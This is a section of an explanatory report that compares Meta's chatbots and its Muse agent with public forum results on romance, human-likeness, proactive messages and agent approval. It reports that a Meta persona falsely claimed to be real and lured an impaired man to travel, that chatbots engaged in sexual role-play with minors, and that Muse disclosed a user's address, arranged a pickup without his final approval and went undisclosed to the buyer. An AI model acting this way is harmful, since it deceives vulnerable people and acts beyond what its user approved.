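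## Human-like characters, romance and agents: do the products match the results?

Participants in the 2023 forum also considered how human a chatbot should be allowed to seem, and whether it should be allowed to offend people or act as a romantic partner. The table gives the percentage in favor of each proposal after deliberation, from the results of Chang and colleagues.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
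|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible, even if users are not informed | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible if users are informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Let chatbots use emotional cues, only if users are informed | 68 | 76 | 69 | 61 |
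| Make chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Let an assistant give answers some people find offensive | 37 | 33 | 41 | 38 |
| Let an entertaining character give such answers | 46 | 45 | 49 | 53 |

The results on human-likeness follow the usual pattern, in which people accept a feature if users are told about it. Between 64 and 79% opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible without telling users, but majorities everywhere accepted it if users were informed. Romance is an exception, because fewer than four in ten supported it even when the proposal specified that users were informed. Adding a notice would therefore not be enough to bring a company's product in line with this result.

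In the first survey, before deliberation, between 68 and 78% of participants already favored the limit on romance, too. Only Germany's average score changed significantly afterwards, falling slightly.

Two details complicate the forum's support for limiting romance with chatbots. A third proposal, which did not mention romance, would have let users interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". It won 64% in Brazil, so at least 42% of Brazilian participants must have supported both this freedom and the limit on romance. The people most likely to use such chatbots were also more permissive. Americans who had used AI chatbots were 20 to 30 points more favorable to unrestricted use, including romance, than those who had not, and deliberation narrowed the gap only slightly. Meta could argue for overruling the forum on the grounds that a majority should not decide what a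 willing adult does in a private chat, but it does not appear to have made that argument publicly.

In Meta's April 2024 summary, Broxmeyer reported that participants accepted human-like chatbots if people were informed, but did not mention the limit on romance, which had more support in all four countries. The summary was short and had to omit most results, and Stanford's full report, released the same month, included the figures. Still, anyone who read only Meta's summary would not have learned that the public wanted this limit.

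Participants in the 2024 forum supported human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and again wanted transparency. Stanford CDDRL reports that they wanted agents to tell users when they were picking up on such cues and responding in human-like ways.

### What Reuters reported

In August 2025, Reuters published two reports by Jeff Horwitz on Meta's chatbots. One described an internal standards document that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Staff from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

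The other report concerned Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American with cognitive impairment after a stroke. The New Daily's *How a grandfather died after a flirty Meta AI chatbot’s invite* (2025) recounts how a flirtatious persona on Facebook Messenger assured him it was real and suggested he travel to New York to meet. He packed a suitcase and left to catch a train, but had a fatal fall on the way. Meta itself had created the persona. It declined to comment to Reuters on the death or on why its chatbots could claim to be real people.

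Reuters found that the conversation had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the notice soon scrolled out of view. This technically matched the most popular single answer in 2023, a one-time notice. But participants who wanted users to be informed are very unlikely to have meant a notice that the chatbot then contradicts. The case conflicts with the results on both disclosure and romance.

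It is also hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. The conversation took place in March 2025, about 17 months after the forum. Whatever the strategy was by then, it did not prevent a romantic persona from deceiving a cognitively impaired man.

### Meta's changes for teenagers

The forums sampled adults and did not ask about minors, so their results are not evidence for or against the restrictions Meta has since introduced for teenagers. Those restrictions are Meta's main response to criticism of its chatbots.

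Meta's changes began before the Reuters reports. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured, but then restricted what those accounts could do. In late August, two weeks after the Reuters reports, Meta said it was retraining its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to a smaller selection of AI characters. By then a US senator had opened an inquiry and 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. In September the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on young people.

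In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block particular AI characters or turn off their teenagers' private chats with all of them. Fortune (2025) linked the changes to continuing criticism of Meta over harm to children, when lawsuits were blaming chatbots for some teenagers' suicides. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version ready.

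In July 2026, Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In August it agreed to major changes to protect children on its platforms (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026). That agreement shows the pressure on Meta over minors in general, but is weaker evidence about its chatbots. In October it added parental supervision to the Meta AI app, which lets parents see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The tools are global and also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

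For most of these changes, the evidence of what prompted them is their timing, which can mislead. But Meta itself said that it removed the passages on children after questions from Reuters. It has provided no evidence this specific that any forum result on generative AI influenced its decisions.

### Romantic chat with adults

When Reuters published its reports, Meta had not changed the standards that allowed romantic role-play with adults. Its later restrictions on romance applied to teenagers, and it does not appear to have announced any for adults. Meta therefore still seems to allow romantic chat with adults, within its limits on explicit content.

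This is the clearest mismatch between a forum result and a Meta product, because the proposal was specific and the majorities were large in all four countries. The participants were adults answering a question about chatbots in general, so the result applies most directly to adult users, whose access Meta did not change.

Regulators have paid less attention to romance between adults and chatbots than to deception. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it human. The law addresses what happened to Wongbandue without banning flirtation. It is closer to the forum's results on human-likeness, where disclosure was enough for most participants, than to the forum's result on romance.

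### How neutral is the default?

Meta AI broadly fits the more neutral default that Meta credits partly to the 2023 forum. It starts as a general-purpose assistant, and users who want a persona have to choose a character.

Offering a bland assistant with livelier characters available on request matches the results fairly well, because participants held the two kinds of chatbot to different standards. In every country, more people were willing to let an entertaining character give offence than were willing to let an assistant do so. After deliberation, 52 to 68% wanted task-based chatbots to refuse questions outside their purpose, compared with 48 to 58% for entertaining characters.

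But a default only sets how a conversation starts, and The Wall Street Journal found that Meta AI, like the characters, would take part in sexual role-play if users steered it there. Participants who wanted an inoffensive default may have accepted that users could change it, but most of them wanted the limit on romance to apply to chatbots generally.

The forum is also unlikely to have led Meta to separate the assistant from the characters, because Meta introduced both in September 2023, a month before the forum met. The original characters included an earlier version of the persona that Wongbandue later chatted with. In July 2024, three months after publishing the results, Meta expanded the characters, which were less neutral than the assistant, by letting Americans create their own. The forum may still have affected some later choice about tone.

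Meta's claim about a neutral default refers to agents, but it remains difficult to check against Meta's newest agent, Muse, because the launch announcement does not describe Muse's starting personality. Users can name their Muse, create an avatar for it and customize how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Letting users set the style is in keeping with the 2025 forum, where participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture through direct input rather than guesses based on location or language.

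### Chatbots that message first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customizable chatbots to message users unprompted and to refer to earlier conversations. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. A chatbot could follow up only if the user had started a conversation and sent at least five messages within the previous 14 days. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another.

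The 2024 forum did not ask specifically about unprompted follow-up messages. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants preferred AI to ask clarifying questions before answering. Clarifying questions help an agent carry out a request the user has already made, whereas a follow-up message is meant to restart a conversation the user has left. Someone could easily want clarifying questions and dislike follow-up messages, so Meta can't cite that preference as support for unprompted messages.

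Another 2024 finding is more favorable to Meta. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. But fewer also agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI, which weakens one argument for companion chatbots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in 2025 that AI friends could help people who have too few human ones. In the 2023 forum, agreement that chatbots would make people less lonely also stayed below half in every country except Spain.

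These results don't show clear support for or opposition to chatbots that message first. The 2024 participants preferred user control, so whether the product matches the results would depend more on whether users can easily turn the messages off than on whether the chatbot sends them. A chatbot that stops after one ignored message gives users some control, but only after it has contacted them.

### Muse and the wish for final approval

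Muse is Meta's most direct test of the forum results on agents. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

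Ten months earlier, participants in the 2025 forum had been more open to agents that needed the user's final approval. According to Meta's summary, they supported agents for repetitive and lower-risk tasks but urged caution on complex, high-risk medical and financial ones. They also consistently prioritized being told when they were dealing with an agent.

Muse's documented permissions match much of this. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users decide which apps it can access and what it may do in them, such as only reading email or also sending messages. They can also see a full record of what it has done and plans to do. This fits the views of the 2024 participants, who were less comfortable with agents completing tasks by themselves if they could not see what was happening.

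A separate system called Sentinel enforces the permissions. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Lower-risk tasks that are already authorized can go ahead without a new request. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving things without thinking. This is a good reason not to ask constantly, and it fits the forum's distinction between low-risk and high-risk tasks. It is hard to decide, though, which tasks are low-risk and whether permission for one action covers the next.

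The published rules for medical tasks are strict. HealthEx, a company that lets patients connect their health records to Muse, requires Muse to show users its plan and get their explicit approval before each action. *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse* (Pennic, 2026) gives the examples of setting a reminder to refill a prescription and drafting a message to a doctor. Both are fairly minor tasks, so the rule as written is at least as cautious as participants asked for.

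It is less clear whether users approve each financial decision. Muse asks before making purchases, and for some payments it can use a one-time card that hides the user's real card details. It can also connect to bank, investment and mortgage accounts through Plaid, a financial data company. McGuirk (2026), writing for Plaid in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, says that people control whether to connect their accounts. This gives Muse permission to see an account, but McGuirk does not say whether users also approve each financial decision. Muse may still ask before any sensitive financial action, as Meta's general rule implies.

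An incident later that September showed how the permissions could fall short. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that someone was coming. The buyer waited outside Robb's building and eventually left.

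David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the company had consistently found in similar cases that Muse followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood pointed out that this did not explain what had happened to Robb, but also that Robb's screenshots did not prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) gives a more detailed account, taken from The Guardian, that suggests how both sides could be right. Muse had offered Robb a choice between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", expecting to approve individual offers later, but this let Muse answer all his Marketplace messages using the information he had given it, including his address. Robb said Meta had told him it would make this clearer. Muse also generated a message saying it had never asked for consent, but a language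 model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of what went wrong.

If that account is correct, Robb agreed to a category of actions in advance but did not get to approve the sale, the release of his address or the visit, so Muse had his permission but not his final approval in any ordinary sense. The forum's results don't rule out standing permissions for routine replies about whether an item is available, but inviting a stranger to someone's home is harder to describe as a lower-risk task, even though it is neither medical nor financial.

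The buyer's experience conflicts with the results more plainly. He told The Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb throughout, and Robb had assumed that Meta would label the messages as coming from Muse. Participants in 2025 wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, but the buyer got no such notice. Earlier forums had asked about a related situation. In 2023, 52 to 67% opposed letting people use chatbots to help with their human relationships without the other person knowing, and the 2024 participants found such help more acceptable if the other person was informed. These questions concerned relationships rather than sales, but the buyer had at least as much reason to want to know, since he was about to take his family to the address.

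Where Muse matches the results, the forum is only one possible reason. Meta had the 2025 findings before it launched Muse, so the findings could have shaped Muse's approval rules. But OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, already asked users to confirm actions such as placing an order or sending an email. Meta also had strong commercial reasons to reassure people before asking for access to their inboxes and bank accounts. Its launch announcement describes Muse's safeguards at length and does not mention the forum.
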